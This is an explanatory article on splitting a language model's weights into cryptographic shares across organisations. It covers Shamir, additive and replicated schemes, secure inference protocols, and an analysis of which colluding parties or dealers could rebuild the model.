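# Secret-sharing a model's weights across parties: collusion, communication cost and feasibility for large language models

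## What it means to split a model's weights into shares

A trained AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with an input. Secret sharing, a cryptographic method that Adi Shamir and George Blakley invented independently in 1979, splits a number into several random-looking pieces called shares. A single share carries no information about the number, but enough shares together restore it. If a developer splits every weight in a model this way and gives the shares to different organisations, they hold the model jointly and none of them has a copy. A related set of techniques, secure multi-party computation (MPC), lets them compute on the shares without recombining them, so in principle they can run the model while its weights stay hidden from all of them.

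### What the weights do

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on the open release of AI models, defines weights as the numerical parameters that determine a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different aspects of its input. Researchers who studied weight theft, quoted in SecurityWeek, describe weights more plainly as "a very, very long series of numbers", which may run to billions or trillions.

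Nearly all large language models arrange these numbers in a Transformer, a stack of similar layers. Text enters as tokens (words or fragments of words), each represented by a list of numbers, or vector. Inside a layer, the program multiplies the vectors by weight matrices to get three new sets of vectors: queries, keys and values. It then multiplies queries by keys to score how strongly each token should draw on each other token. A function called softmax turns the scores into proportions by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. The program mixes the values in those proportions and multiplies the result by further weight matrices. Between two of these matrices it applies an activation function such as GELU, a smooth curve that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero. Normalisation steps keep the vectors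 at a steady scale, which requires dividing by a standard deviation. The intermediate values passed between steps are called activations.

Almost all of a model's weights are in its matrices, and softmax and GELU contain none. Once the numbers are in shares, the matrix steps behave very differently from the nonlinear steps (softmax, GELU and normalisation). *SecDTD* (2026), a system for secure Transformer inference (running a trained model), handles the query–key product, softmax, normalisation and GELU as separate stages and uses different cryptographic tools for different stages. According to *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026), the nonlinear steps account for most of the overhead. Most of the overhead of running a shared model therefore comes from steps that contain almost none of the weights the parties want to protect.

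The weights need particular protection because they are the product of expensive training. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who directs a research centre at the American think tank RAND, calls the weights the culmination of many costly prerequisites and cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4. A thief who copies the file skips all of those steps. RAND concludes that stolen weights would give an attacker "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". With suitable chips, the thief can run the model without permission and retrain it to remove any refusals the developer built in. The developer can cut off a customer who uses the model through its servers, but nobody can recall a copied file.

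### Three sharing schemes

Secret sharing works on whole numbers in a fixed range, and weights are usually fractions, so they must first be converted. *EncFormer* (2026), another secure-inference system, multiplies each real number by 2^F, where F is a publicly known number of binary places, and stores the result as an integer modulo a power of two. With F = 4, a weight of 0.75 becomes 0.75 × 16 = 12. If the modulus is 256, arithmetic wraps around from 255 to 0, so a weight of −0.75 becomes −12, which is stored as 244. Real systems use much larger moduli, commonly 2^64, but work the same way.

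Additive sharing is the simplest scheme. To share a weight of 12 between two parties, the developer draws a random number from 0 to 255, say 201, and gives it to the first party. The second party gets 67, which makes the shares add up to 12 modulo 256 (201 + 67 = 268 = 256 + 12). Neither party can learn anything about the weight from its own share. The first share is random. The second depends on the weight, but a weight of 200 would also have produced 67 if the random draw had been 133, which was just as likely as 201. With n parties, the developer draws n − 1 random numbers and computes the last share. Recovering the weight requires all n shares, so it can't be recovered if any share is lost.

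Shamir's scheme removes that fragility. For example, with a prime modulus of 17, a secret of 12 and a randomly chosen slope of 5 define the line y = 12 + 5x. Each party receives the line's height at its own position, modulo 17. At x = 1, 2 and 3 the heights are 17, 22 and 27, so the parties receive 0, 5 and 10. Any two parties can recover the secret, which is the height at x = 0. The first and second parties see that the line rises by 5 per step, so its height at x = 0 is 0 − 5 = −5, which is 12 modulo 17. The first and third parties see a rise of 10 over two steps, which gives the same slope and the same secret.

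A single party learns nothing about the secret from its share. The party holding the 5 knows that secret + 2 × slope = 5 modulo 17. If the secret is 12, the slope is 5; if it is 3, the slope is 1; if it is 0, the slope is 11. Each candidate secret from 0 to 16 fits exactly one slope, and the developer drew the slope at random with equal chances, so all 17 candidates remain as likely as they were before the party saw its share. This secrecy depends on the wrap-around. In ordinary arithmetic, the party would have received 22 and could have concluded that the secret was even, because twice a whole number is always even.

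The same argument works for larger groups. The collusion threshold, t, is the largest number of parties that can pool their shares and still learn nothing about the secret; t + 1 parties can rebuild it. (Many textbooks use t for the number needed to rebuild, which is one higher.) The developer replaces the line with a polynomial of degree t with random coefficients. If t parties pool their points and guess a secret, the guess gives them t + 1 points, and exactly one polynomial of degree t passes through them. Every possible guess therefore matches one polynomial, and all the polynomials were equally likely, so the parties cannot tell which guess is right, however much computing power they have. Additive sharing has the same property with t = n − 1.

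In three-party systems, replicated sharing starts with an additive split of the weight into three numbers, for instance 12 = 41 + 150 + 77 modulo 256. Each party then receives two of them: the first gets 41 and 150, the second 150 and 77, and the third 77 and 41. Any two parties together hold all three numbers. A single party lacks one, which could be anything from 0 to 255, so the weight could also be any of those values. The threshold is 1, as in the Shamir example, but each party stores twice as much. Designers accept the extra storage because replicating the numbers makes multiplication on shares more efficient.

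Cutting the weight file into pieces does not hide the weights from the parties that hold them. A party that held the first twenty layers of a model would have the real weights for those layers and would need to find only the rest.

### What the parties might do

Cryptographers classify parties by how they might misbehave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from everything it sees. *SecureRouter* (2026), which selects among several models under encryption, adopts this as the standard assumption of private-inference work. A malicious party may depart from the protocol in any way. If the holder of 67 in the additive example submits 68 instead, the reconstructed weight is 13/16, or 0.8125, and plain additive sharing cannot detect the error. Protocols that withstand malicious parties add checks, which require more time and communication.

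Security depends on how many parties are corrupt, meaning controlled by an adversary, as well as on how those parties behave. An honest-majority protocol is secure only while fewer than half of the parties are corrupt. Three-party replicated sharing is in this category, since it tolerates one corrupt party out of three. A dishonest-majority protocol keeps its guarantees when half or more of the parties are corrupt, and the strongest kind tolerates all but one. Any useful two-party protocol has to be dishonest-majority, because one corrupt party is already half.

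All these protocols assume non-collusion, meaning that no more than t parties will pool their shares. Security against malicious parties does not guarantee this. The two holders of the 0.75 weight can follow every step of a protocol correctly and then recover the weight by adding their shares, 201 and 67, outside it. The protocol's checks would not detect this, because neither party broke its rules. An intruder who breaks into t + 1 of the parties can also recover the weights, without anyone's consent. *FuseFSS* (2026), which speeds up the nonlinear steps of a language model on shares, works in what its paper calls the common "two non-colluding servers" setting and assumes that at most one of the two is corrupt. Whether that assumption holds depends on the two organisations and their computer security, and cannot be proved mathematically.

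### Who wants to share weights, and for what

In an early paper on this idea for neural networks, *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (2018), Martic, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind asked whether two or more parties could train a model jointly "such that each party has to consent to every forward (inference) and backward pass". They noted that MPC and homomorphic encryption (encryption that permits computation on the encrypted data) could do this, but rejected both for training large networks because of the overhead. They proposed dividing the parameters themselves among the parties instead, which has lower overhead but gives a weaker guarantee.

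*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) gives what has become the working definition of shared model governance, which is distributing control over a model's training or inference across several parties so that either can happen only if all of them agree. The paper also describes the version discussed here, in which a model's creator splits each parameter into shares and distributes them among shareholders. It lists this as an open problem because demonstrations were lacking and the best encrypted deep learning it cites ran about 100 times slower than ordinary computation.

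Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) give several reasons for sharing control of a model in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. Actors who pool data, computing power or talent to build a model may want a guarantee that they will all share in later profits. A public body and a company may disagree about deployment. A firm might also share control with an outsider to prove that it complies with a law, since the outsider would then know how and when the model runs. Bluemke and colleagues compare existing practice to a safe-deposit box with several keys, and see MPC as a way to enforce agreements cryptographically, where contracts can only punish violations after the fact. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that a laboratory worried about the risks a competitor might take could grant the competitor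 some control over its own system in exchange for some control over the competitor's.

The same work raises the objection that stakeholders who can each stop a system might stop it so often that it becomes useless, and that where a society has come to depend on the system, they can threaten a shutdown to coerce others. Additive sharing has this problem because it requires all parties to agree, so any one of them can disable the model by refusing to take part. Shamir's scheme with a lower threshold t removes the individual veto, but then a large enough group can act against the wishes of the rest. No choice of t avoids both problems, because any party or group that can veto a use of the model can also block its use altogether.

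A single company might also split a model's weights to protect them from theft, keeping the shares in its own data centres or giving some to contractors it only partly trusts. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) observes that building a large model takes many teams, so many people have access to the weights, and it lists encrypted processing among the newer defences. *SLIP* (2024) writes a language model's weight matrices as a sum of two parts, each held by a different party, and gives a protocol meant to stop one party from working out the other's part. Sharing protects only against theft of the file. Someone who can send the model enough queries may still be able to imitate it from its answers, which are unencrypted however the weights are stored.

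### Shares in storage and shares in use

The most concrete political proposal is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note on artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the research organisation Forethought. Its author describes it as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The proposed project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. "If technically feasible", the project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founding member a part, and decryption would require two thirds of them to agree. A footnote in the newsletter edition, *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests Shamir's scheme or something similar. Two thirds of nine is six, so t would be 5.

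The stated purpose is to guard against defection by the United States, such as seizing the project's data centres after creating AGI. If each member held one share, the United States would need five partners to decrypt the weights. But six of the other eight members could decrypt them without the United States. The proposal's voting rules would not let those six approve a release, because it requires a two-thirds majority and the United States has 52% of the votes. The cryptography would therefore enforce a different rule from the treaty, unless the designers gave the United States extra shares or required its share in every case.

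The shares are easy to store. A Shamir share is as large as the secret, so a model with seven billion weights at two bytes each, or 14 GB, needs 14 GB per member and 126 GB across nine. The shares can be made much smaller by encrypting the file once with an ordinary cipher, giving every member a copy of the encrypted file, and splitting only the key into shares. The key is typically 16 to 32 bytes long. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a similar idea called "model locking", in which chips would encrypt the weights during training and an oversight body would control the decryption keys. In more advanced versions, several parties would have to authorise a release together.

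To run the model, the parties must combine their shares of the key and decrypt the weights, and from then on the complete weights exist on some machine. Whoever controls that machine can copy them, and the six members cannot take back the consent they gave. In Forethought's scenario, the danger is a seizure of data centres, which is where the decrypted weights would be. (The proposal adds kill switches for the data centres, which suggests that it does not rely on encryption alone.) Whoever splits the weights has also had them whole, so the other members must trust that no copy survived.

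Martic and colleagues defined the goal as consent to every pass through the model. That requires a stronger scheme, in which the weights stay in shares while the model runs and the parties take part in each query. Adding shared numbers requires no communication, because each party can add its own shares. Multiplying them normally requires messages between the parties, and the nonlinear steps require more elaborate protocols. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* gives a figure of 256 GB for the one-time key material needed for a single query to LLaMA2-7B, a seven-billion-weight model from Meta, using a method that prepares keys in advance to reduce later communication. That is about 18 times the size of the stored model, and it protects only against semi-honest parties. More than 90% of the material consists of keys of a type used for small lookup tables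 in the nonlinear steps, so most of it would probably be needed even if the weights were not secret.

Many published results on secure inference are for systems that hide something other than the weights. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026) reviews 62 papers on systems that hide the user's input, the model's parameters, or both. *FuseFSS* treats the parameters as public unless stated otherwise and hides the client's input and the activations. Its methods can also work with secret-shared weights, but a running time measured with public weights does not include the time needed to multiply by shared ones.

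## How a model runs while its weights stay shared

*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) divides the work of running a shared model between a model owner, a client and three computing parties. The owner splits the weights into shares and sends each computing party its shares, and the client does the same with its prompt. The computing parties then run the model layer by layer. They start each layer with shares of its weights and of the previous layer's output, and finish with shares of its output. After the last layer, they send their shares of the result to the client, who recombines them. No computing party sees a weight or an activation. Because every layer takes in shares and produces shares, the method works for a model of any depth. The computing parties do know the model's architecture, such as the number of layers and the size of each matrix, which they need to run it.

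A token enters the model as a number, its position in the vocabulary, and the model looks up the vector for that position in a table of weights. Reading a single row of the table would show the parties which token the client sent, so in the system of Dong and colleagues they compare the secret number with every position in the vocabulary. This gives a list of secret bits that are all 0 except for a 1 at the token's position, and multiplying the list by the table gives the token's vector, still in shares. In the earlier system *MPCFormer* (2022), the client makes the list, so the parties don't have to do the comparisons, but this requires a change to the model.

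### Multiplying by a shared weight

Inside the layer, the parties first multiply the token's vector by the query, key and value matrices. Each entry of the result is a sum of products of activations and weights. Each party can do the additions on its own shares, but not the multiplications. If x is an activation with shares x₀ and x₁, and w is a weight with shares w₀ and w₁, then xw = x₀w₀ + x₀w₁ + x₁w₀ + x₁w₁. One party can compute x₀w₀ and the other x₁w₁, but neither holds both factors of either middle term. If one party sent the other its share of w, the other could reconstruct the weight.

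The usual solution, which Donald Beaver published in 1991, uses two random numbers a and b and their product c = ab. Someone prepares this "Beaver triple" in advance and gives each party shares of all three numbers. The parties subtract their shares of a from their shares of x, and their shares of b from their shares of w, and exchange the results. Both now know x − a and w − b, and they use the identity

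xw = c + (x − a)b + (w − b)a + (x − a)(w − b).

If x = 3, w = 4, a = 5, b = 7 and c = 35, the parties learn that x − a = −2 and w − b = −3, and the identity gives xw = 35 − 14 − 15 + 6 = 12.

Each party can do this sum on its own shares without knowing a, b or c, because multiplying a share by a public number is a local step. Suppose we work modulo 256 and the first party's shares of a, b and c are 30, 200 and 90, while the second party's are 231, 63 and 201. The first party computes 90 − 2 × 200 − 3 × 30 + 6 = −394, which is 118 modulo 256. The second leaves out the 6, because only one party should add it, and gets 201 − 2 × 63 − 3 × 231 = −618, which is 150 modulo 256. These results are shares of the product, 12, since 118 + 150 = 268, which is 12 modulo 256.

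The published −3 reveals nothing about the weight, because b hides it just as the random draw does in additive sharing. That protection fails if b masks a second weight. If that weight were 9, the parties would see 2 as well as −3 and know that the two weights differ by 5. An unchanged weight can keep its mask across queries, because publishing −3 again adds no information. However, a and c must be new for each query.

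The same identity works for whole matrices, which saves a lot of traffic. If X holds the activations, W holds the weights, A and B are random matrices of matching sizes, and C = AB, then XW = C + (X − A)B + A(W − B) + (X − A)(W − B). Multiplying the vectors of ten tokens, with four numbers each, by a 4 × 4 weight matrix takes 160 ordinary multiplications. With a separate triple for each multiplication, the parties would have to open 320 masked numbers. To open a number, they exchange their shares so that both see its value. With a single matrix triple (A, B, C), they open only 56 numbers, 40 for X and 16 for W. This takes one round, an exchange of messages that must finish before the next step can begin. The query, key and value products can share a round because none of them depends on another.

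If the weights are public, each party can multiply its share of X by W without sending anything. In *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction*, Pentyala, Golob and colleagues (2026) run all the matrix steps of a drug-screening model this way, because the competition they entered treated only the drug as secret.

Three parties with replicated shares can multiply by secret weights without a triple. Suppose that x = 3 is split as 10 + 20 + 229 and w = 4 as 100 + 50 + 110, again modulo 256. The first party holds 10 and 20 from x and 100 and 50 from w. The second holds 20 and 229, and 50 and 110. The third holds 229 and 10, and 110 and 100. The full product has nine terms, and for every term at least one party holds both factors, so the parties can divide the terms among them:

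- The first party computes 10 × 100 + 20 × 100 + 10 × 50 = 3,500, which is 172 modulo 256.
- The second computes 20 × 50 + 229 × 50 + 20 × 110 = 14,650, or 58.
- The third computes 229 × 110 + 10 × 110 + 229 × 100 = 49,190, or 38.

These add up to 268, which is 12 modulo 256. Each party now has one piece of the product and needs a second to restore the replicated form, so each sends its piece to a neighbour. Sending 172 unmasked would give the receiver an equation linking the two numbers it lacks. Before sending their pieces, the parties therefore add random masks that sum to zero modulo 256, for example 90, 31 and 135, and the pieces become 6, 89 and 173. Dong and colleagues have the parties generate these masks themselves after a one-time setup.

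For a matrix product, each party adds up all its terms for an output entry before sending anything. In the ten-token example, each party sends 40 numbers, one per entry of the result. The weights never leave the parties, even in masked form, so the traffic for this step depends on the size of the activations, not the number of weights.

### Truncation

Every multiplication leaves the result at the wrong scale. With four binary places, a weight of 0.75 is stored as 12 and an activation of 1.5 as 24. Their product is 288, which represents 1.125 at a scale of 256 instead of 16. The parties must divide by 16 to restore the scale, which gives 18. This step is called truncation. Without it, the scale would grow with every multiplication until the numbers no longer fitted in the modulus.

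Two parties can truncate without communicating, by a method that Pentyala and colleagues take from a 2017 paper. Suppose the modulus is 65,536 and the shares of 288 are 50,000 and 15,824. The first party divides its share by 16 and gets 3,125. The second negates its share to get 49,712, divides by 16 to get 3,107, and negates again to get 62,429. The new shares add up to 65,554, which is 18 modulo 65,536.

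The answer may be off by one in the last place, which is harmless, but occasionally it is badly wrong because the shares add up to the value without wrapping around. If the shares of 288 were 100 and 188, for example, the same steps would give −4,078, which represents about −255 instead of 1.125. The chance of this here is about 1 in 228. With the 64-bit numbers and 16 binary places that Pentyala and colleagues use, the chance would be roughly one in four billion for a value of 1.125, and higher for larger values.

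Another method uses a prepared random number and the same number divided by 16, such as 1,600 and 100, both in shares. The parties open 288 + 1,600 = 1,888, divide it by 16 in public to get 118, and subtract their shares of 100, which leaves shares of 18. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) uses such pairs with a variant of Shamir's scheme that packs several secrets into one sharing. Truncation is a minor step in a protocol's design, but it happens so often that it took about 18% of the running time in the tests of *FuseFSS* on BERT-base, a language model with 110 million weights.

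### Attention, and the problem of signs

The parties now hold shares of the token's query, key and value. They also keep shares of the keys and values of earlier tokens, so they compute these only once. To get the token's scores, they multiply its query by every key. The query and keys are all secret activations, so this step requires communication even in systems where the weights are public.

The next step is softmax. Implementations usually subtract the largest score from all the others first to keep the exponentials from growing too large, so the parties have to find the largest of several secret numbers. Comparing two numbers means finding the sign of their difference, which a party can't read from its own share. In the example of the 0.75 weight, one party held 201. If the other share is 67, the value is 12, but if it is 43, the value is 244, which stands for −12. The sign depends on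 whether adding the lower bits of the two shares produces a carry, which neither party can work out alone.

The older method converts the shares into shares of individual bits. Each secret bit is shared as two bits whose exclusive OR (XOR, which is 1 if they differ) equals the secret. The parties then add their two shares using an addition circuit like a processor's, and the top bit of the result is the sign. XOR gates in the circuit need no messages, but AND gates do because each one multiplies two secret bits. In the simplest circuit, the carry moves up one bit at a time, so a 64-bit number takes about 64 rounds. Faster circuits need fewer rounds but more data.

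Function secret sharing (FSS) avoids most of this exchange. It splits a function into two keys, one for each party. Each party evaluates its key on the same public input and gets a share of the function's value, and neither key alone reveals the function. But the activation x is secret, so the parties first have to hide it. A dealer, an extra party trusted not to collude, has given them shares of a random mask r, and they reveal x + r to each other. This sum is uniformly random whatever x is, so it can be the public input.

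The parties then find the sign of x by binary subtraction. For 8-bit numbers, the top bit of x is the XOR of three bits: the top bit of x + r, the top bit of r, and a bit that is 1 if the lower seven bits of x + r are smaller than those of r. Take x = −12, stored as 244, and r = 100. The parties open 244 + 100 − 256 = 88. The top bits of 88 and 100 are both 0, and 88 is less than 100, so the result is 1 and x is negative. If x were 12, they would open 112, which is not less than 100, and the result would be 0. The parties don't know r, but the dealer has given them shares of its top bit and a pair of FSS keys for the function "is the input less than 100?".

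The keys could hide the 100 if the dealer wrote down the answer for every possible input and split each answer into shares. Each party would get one list of random-looking numbers. Both would look up the same position and get shares of the right answer, but neither could tell where the answers change from 1 to 0. For 64-bit numbers the lists would be impossibly long, with 2^63 entries each, so real keys use a tree of pseudorandom numbers instead. Each party starts from its own random seed and follows the bits of the public input down the tree, generating a new number at each level and adjusting it with a correction stored in the key. The two parties' numbers differ as long as the input's bits match those of the hidden threshold. At the first bit that doesn't match, the corrections make the parties' outputs combine to 1 if the input is smaller than the threshold and to 0 if it is larger. After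 that, their numbers are identical and cancel out.

According to Pentyala and colleagues, one comparison takes 63 such steps and a key of more than a kilobyte, but no messages beyond those that open the masked value. In their tests on a version of their model that keeps the weights and both inputs secret, bit conversion needed 1,727 rounds, while FSS needed 90 rounds and about a twelfth of the online traffic.

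### Approximating the curves

The only arithmetic the parties can do is addition and multiplication, so they approximate an exponential or GELU curve with polynomials and use comparisons to choose the right polynomial for each input.

Dong and colleagues divide GELU into four pieces. Below −4 they set the result to 0, and above 3 they return the input unchanged. They use a polynomial of degree 3 between −4 and −1.95, and one of degree 6 between −1.95 and 3. The parties can't know which piece applies, so they compute them all, multiply each by a secret bit that is 1 only for the right piece, and add up the results. The largest error is about 0.014. For the exponential in softmax, they use (1 + x/32)^32, which takes a division by a power of two and five squarings. They set the exponential to 0 when x is below −14. At x = −1 the approximation gives 0.362, compared with the true value of 0.368.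 To avoid a separate division for each score, the parties compute the reciprocal of the sum of the exponentials once and multiply each exponential by it.

*FuseFSS* also uses function secret sharing (FSS) to choose the piece. It represents each curve as a list of intervals, with a polynomial for each, plus any extra yes-or-no bits the calculation needs. A compiler turns this description into two FSS evaluations on the masked public value. One returns shares of all the bits, and the other works as a lookup table, returning shares of the polynomial's coefficients for the interval containing x. The parties then evaluate that polynomial with Beaver triples, without learning which interval it came from.

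The dealer has to shift the intervals by r because the parties look them up with x + r. After the shift, an interval may wrap past the end of the range and split in two. Whether this happens depends on r, so the size of a key could reveal something about r and therefore about x. The compiler prevents this by padding every table to the same size. In a test on a single GELU step, padding raised the time from 0.26 to 1.01 milliseconds.

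*FuseFSS* compares its system with SIGMA, a 2024 system that also runs language models with FSS on graphics processors but has a separately designed protocol for each curve. *FuseFSS* replaced only those protocols, so the comparison isolates their effect fairly well. On BERT and GPT-style models, it was 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as SIGMA, sent 9–16% less data and needed 20–24% less key material. On LLaMA-7B, it was only 1.09 to 1.22 times as fast. The two systems handle matrix products and attention in largely the same way, which limits how much computing the curves faster can help. Within softmax, *FuseFSS* made the exponential and reciprocal about 4.5 times as fast, and finding the largest score became the slowest part.

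Once the parties have the softmax proportions, they multiply them by the values, multiply the result by another weight matrix, and add the token's original vector, which is a local step. For normalisation they can compute the mean locally, but they need multiplications for the squares and an approximation for one over the square root. They then multiply by a weight matrix, apply GELU and multiply by a second matrix. After one more addition they have shares of the layer's output and can begin the next layer. (Models differ in where they normalise.)

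These approximations reduced accuracy little in the published tests. Dong and colleagues ran three BERT-type models on three language tasks, and they scored within 0.011 of the ordinary models. In *FuseFSS*, accuracy on standard tasks changed by −0.25 to +0.59 percentage points. Most of these tests need only a single classification or word from a small model, so they provide little evidence about whether errors build up over a long answer.

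Cruder substitutes need less computation but change the model's behaviour, so developers have to retrain it. *MPCFormer* replaces GELU and softmax with quadratic functions, and *SecFormer* (2024) replaces softmax with a version that squares the scores instead of taking exponentials. When Dong and colleagues replaced BERT's normalisation step with a simpler one without retraining, its score on a grammar test fell from 0.616 to −0.020, no better than guessing. The developer can retrain the model before splitting the weights, but afterwards nobody has a complete copy, and training on shares is much harder than running on them. Zhao and Fang (2026), in *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference*, avoid retraining by using patterns in the unusually large activations that language models produce. This narrows the range of inputs their protocols have to cover, and they report that softmax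 becomes more than five times as fast with no loss of performance.

### Material prepared in advance

The parties can obtain triples, masks, truncation pairs and FSS keys before a query arrives, because none of these depend on the prompt. This preparation is called the offline phase, and the work after the query arrives is the online phase. Most of this material can be used only once. If the same mask r hid two activations, anyone who saw the opened values could subtract them and learn the difference between the activations. *FuseFSS* uses a new mask for every activation and a new set of keys for every query. The supply of material therefore limits how many queries the parties can run.

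In most FSS systems, a dealer produces the material. The dealer doesn't need access to the prompt or the weights, but it knows every mask. If it told one party b, that party could add b to the published w − b and recover the weight w. Two parties can generate triples together without a dealer, using homomorphic encryption or related methods, but this takes more computation and communication. Replicated multiplication needs only the zero-sum masks, which the three parties produce themselves.

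Published running times often leave out the offline phase. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) points out that this is reasonable only if the parties can prepare enough material while no queries are waiting. If queries arrive faster than the parties can prepare material, each query has to wait for its material too. Pentyala and colleagues report an online time of about 5 seconds for a batch of 512 predictions, or about 10 milliseconds per prediction, but their dealer needed 78 seconds to prepare the material for each batch.

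### Who holds the weights

The same arithmetic can work with very different arrangements of the weights. In one, all the computing parties hold shares and none has the whole model. Dong and colleagues do this with three parties, and *SecureRouter* does it with two servers that hold a collection of models in shares.

In the second arrangement, one party holds the weights unencrypted. *LLMs Can Understand Encrypted Prompt* (2023) defines private inference as a protocol between a server with the weights and a client with the input, in which neither learns what the other holds. Systems based on homomorphic encryption usually work this way too. The client encrypts its prompt, and the server computes on it with weights that remain unencrypted on the server, as Huang and colleagues note. The third arrangement makes the weights public, as in the competition that Pentyala and colleagues entered, and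 protects only the input and the activations.

Only the first arrangement provides joint custody. A server that has the weights in the clear can run the model without anyone else's permission, and if the weights are public, anyone can. Researchers' terms for these protections can obscure this difference. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* defines "model privacy" as hiding the server's weights from the client, and "mutual privacy" as protecting both the weights and the client's input. A system can offer both while a single company holds the entire model.

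The choice of protocol doesn't determine whether one party can run the model alone, either. Dong and colleagues note that the model owner may act as one of their three computing parties, with the client as another and a dealer as the third. The computation on shares would be just as secure, but an owner that had kept the original weights wouldn't need the other parties to run the model.

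## Which coalitions can rebuild the model

Any t + 1 parties that pool their shares can rebuild every weight exactly as the developer encoded it and run the model on their own hardware with ordinary software. The other parties do not see this, because it happens outside the protocol, and nobody can take the copy back.

Published security proofs hold only up to a limited number of colluding parties. *CrypTen* (Knott, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a framework for running neural networks on additive shares held by n parties. It proves that an adversary who watches up to n − 1 parties learns nothing, but the proof does not extend to all n. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues) splits a language model among three servers and assumes that at most one is corrupt. *Pencil* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) notes that two colluding servers can break most published schemes for training a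 model on outside servers.

Liu and colleagues' training system does not need the non-collusion assumption. It pairs the model's owner with one data provider at a time, and the owner obtains the unencrypted weights after each training step. Even if all the data providers collude, they cannot learn the model. This suits a company that wants to protect its own model from its data providers, but it gives up joint custody, since one party has the whole model throughout.

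### Coalitions by protocol family

The protocol determines how many parties must collude to rebuild the model, and which ones. Besides the systems already mentioned, the table below includes two that involve different kinds of parties. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) has two computing parties (a model provider and its client) and a dealer. In *PRICURE* (Jarin, 2021), model owners such as hospitals split their models among servers called workers, which are trusted not to exchange shares. The tests included up to 50 owners, so colluding workers could rebuild up to 50 models at once.

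| Protocol family | Systems | Who must collude | What they obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party, server holds the weights | Iron, BOLT | Nobody | The server already has the whole model |
| Two-party, weights in shares | *SecureRouter* | Both servers | All the weights, by adding two shares |
| Two-party with dealer, provider holds the weights | Gupta and colleagues | The dealer and the client | All the weights, by subtracting the masks |
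| Two-party with dealer, weights in shares | *MPCFormer* | Both parties, or the dealer and either party | All the weights, by adding shares or removing masks |
| Three-party replicated | Dong and colleagues; Ditto; Privformer; Cheng and colleagues | Any two parties | All the weights, because two parties hold all three numbers |
| n-party Shamir | *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* | Any t + 1 parties, or more if the scheme packs several weights together | All the weights, by interpolation |
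| n-party additive | Jarin | All the workers | Every owner's model, by adding shares |
| n-party additive with dealer | Knott and colleagues | All n parties, or the dealer and any one party | All the weights, by adding shares or removing masks |

If one Shamir polynomial packs k weights together and hides them from any t parties, its degree is t + k − 1, so it takes t + k parties to recover all the weights. Groups of more than t but fewer than t + k parties can still learn partial information. For example, with two weights packed together and t = 1, two parties get one equation that relates the weights, and three parties recover both.

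Running a model on Shamir shares also limits how high t can be. Two points determine a line, but when the parties multiply their shares of an activation and a weight, they get points on the product of two lines, a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, multiplying two polynomials of degree t gives one of degree 2t, so the standard method needs 2t + 1 parties. Forethought's nine-member proposal, with t = 5, works for a stored key, but multiplying on shares with the same t would require eleven members. With nine, t can be at most 4, and any five members could rebuild the weights. Beaver triples remove this limit, but someone has to produce them.

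### Collusion with the dealer

Knott and colleagues do not count the dealer, the trusted third party that supplies their triples, among the n parties in their theorem. The dealer holds no shares of the weights, but it knows every mask b. All n parties see every masked weight w − b, so any one of them can recover the weights with the dealer's help. With ten computing parties, the dealer and one party could therefore take the entire model, even though nine parties pooling everything they hold would learn nothing without the dealer.

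In Gupta and colleagues' system, the provider adds a mask r to each weight and sends w + r to the client. The dealer generated r, so the dealer and the client can together recover the weights by subtracting r. The dealer and the provider can recover the prompt in the same way. Gupta and colleagues prove security against an adversary who corrupts one of the two computing parties, but they assume the dealer is honest.

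*FuseFSS* keeps the weights public by default, so a dealer colluding with one server can unmask only the client's activations. If a developer instead kept the weights in shares and multiplied by them with the dealer's triples, the same two parties could also recover the weights.

*MPCFormer* has the same weakness. *A Survey on Private Transformer Inference* (2024) describes it as two-party additive sharing with a dealer that supplies Beaver triples. Another survey, *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025), mentions a system in which the user is the dealer and several servers do the computing. This works well for protecting prompts, because users have no reason to leak their own, but poorly for protecting weights. If the servers used the user's triples to multiply by shared weights, the user could recover the weights with the help of only one server.

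With two computing parties and a dealer, any two of the three organisations can rebuild a shared model. The same is true of three-party replicated sharing. Calling the arrangement "two-party" makes it sound as though only one of the three possible pairs is dangerous.

Collusion with a dealer can also happen long after the computation. A party that recorded w − b needs only b to recover w, and a dealer that generated its masks from a short random seed can reproduce b for as long as it keeps the seed. Deleting the seed would prevent this, but the other parties cannot check that the dealer deleted it.

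Two parties can generate FSS keys without a dealer, just as they can generate triples, though Pentyala and colleagues note that this adds work to the offline phase. In Cheng and colleagues' protocol, each of the three servers produces keys for the other two. This doesn't let any new pair of servers rebuild the weights, because any two can already do so from their replicated shares.

### Why taking part is not a veto

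Three-party replicated protocols normally need all three servers to run the model, because each computes some of the terms in every product. Any one operator can therefore stop the joint service by refusing to take part. But the other two servers together hold all three numbers behind every weight, so their operators can leave the protocol, rebuild the whole model and run it without the third.

Colluders who rebuild the model would also get a much faster one. Gupta and colleagues report that LLaMA-7B took 0.37 seconds when run normally and 27 seconds under their two-party protocol, in which the provider holds the weights. Other protocols have different overheads, but a rebuilt model would avoid them all. If one party refuses to take part, the others have a further reason to rebuild the model, because they can no longer use the joint service.

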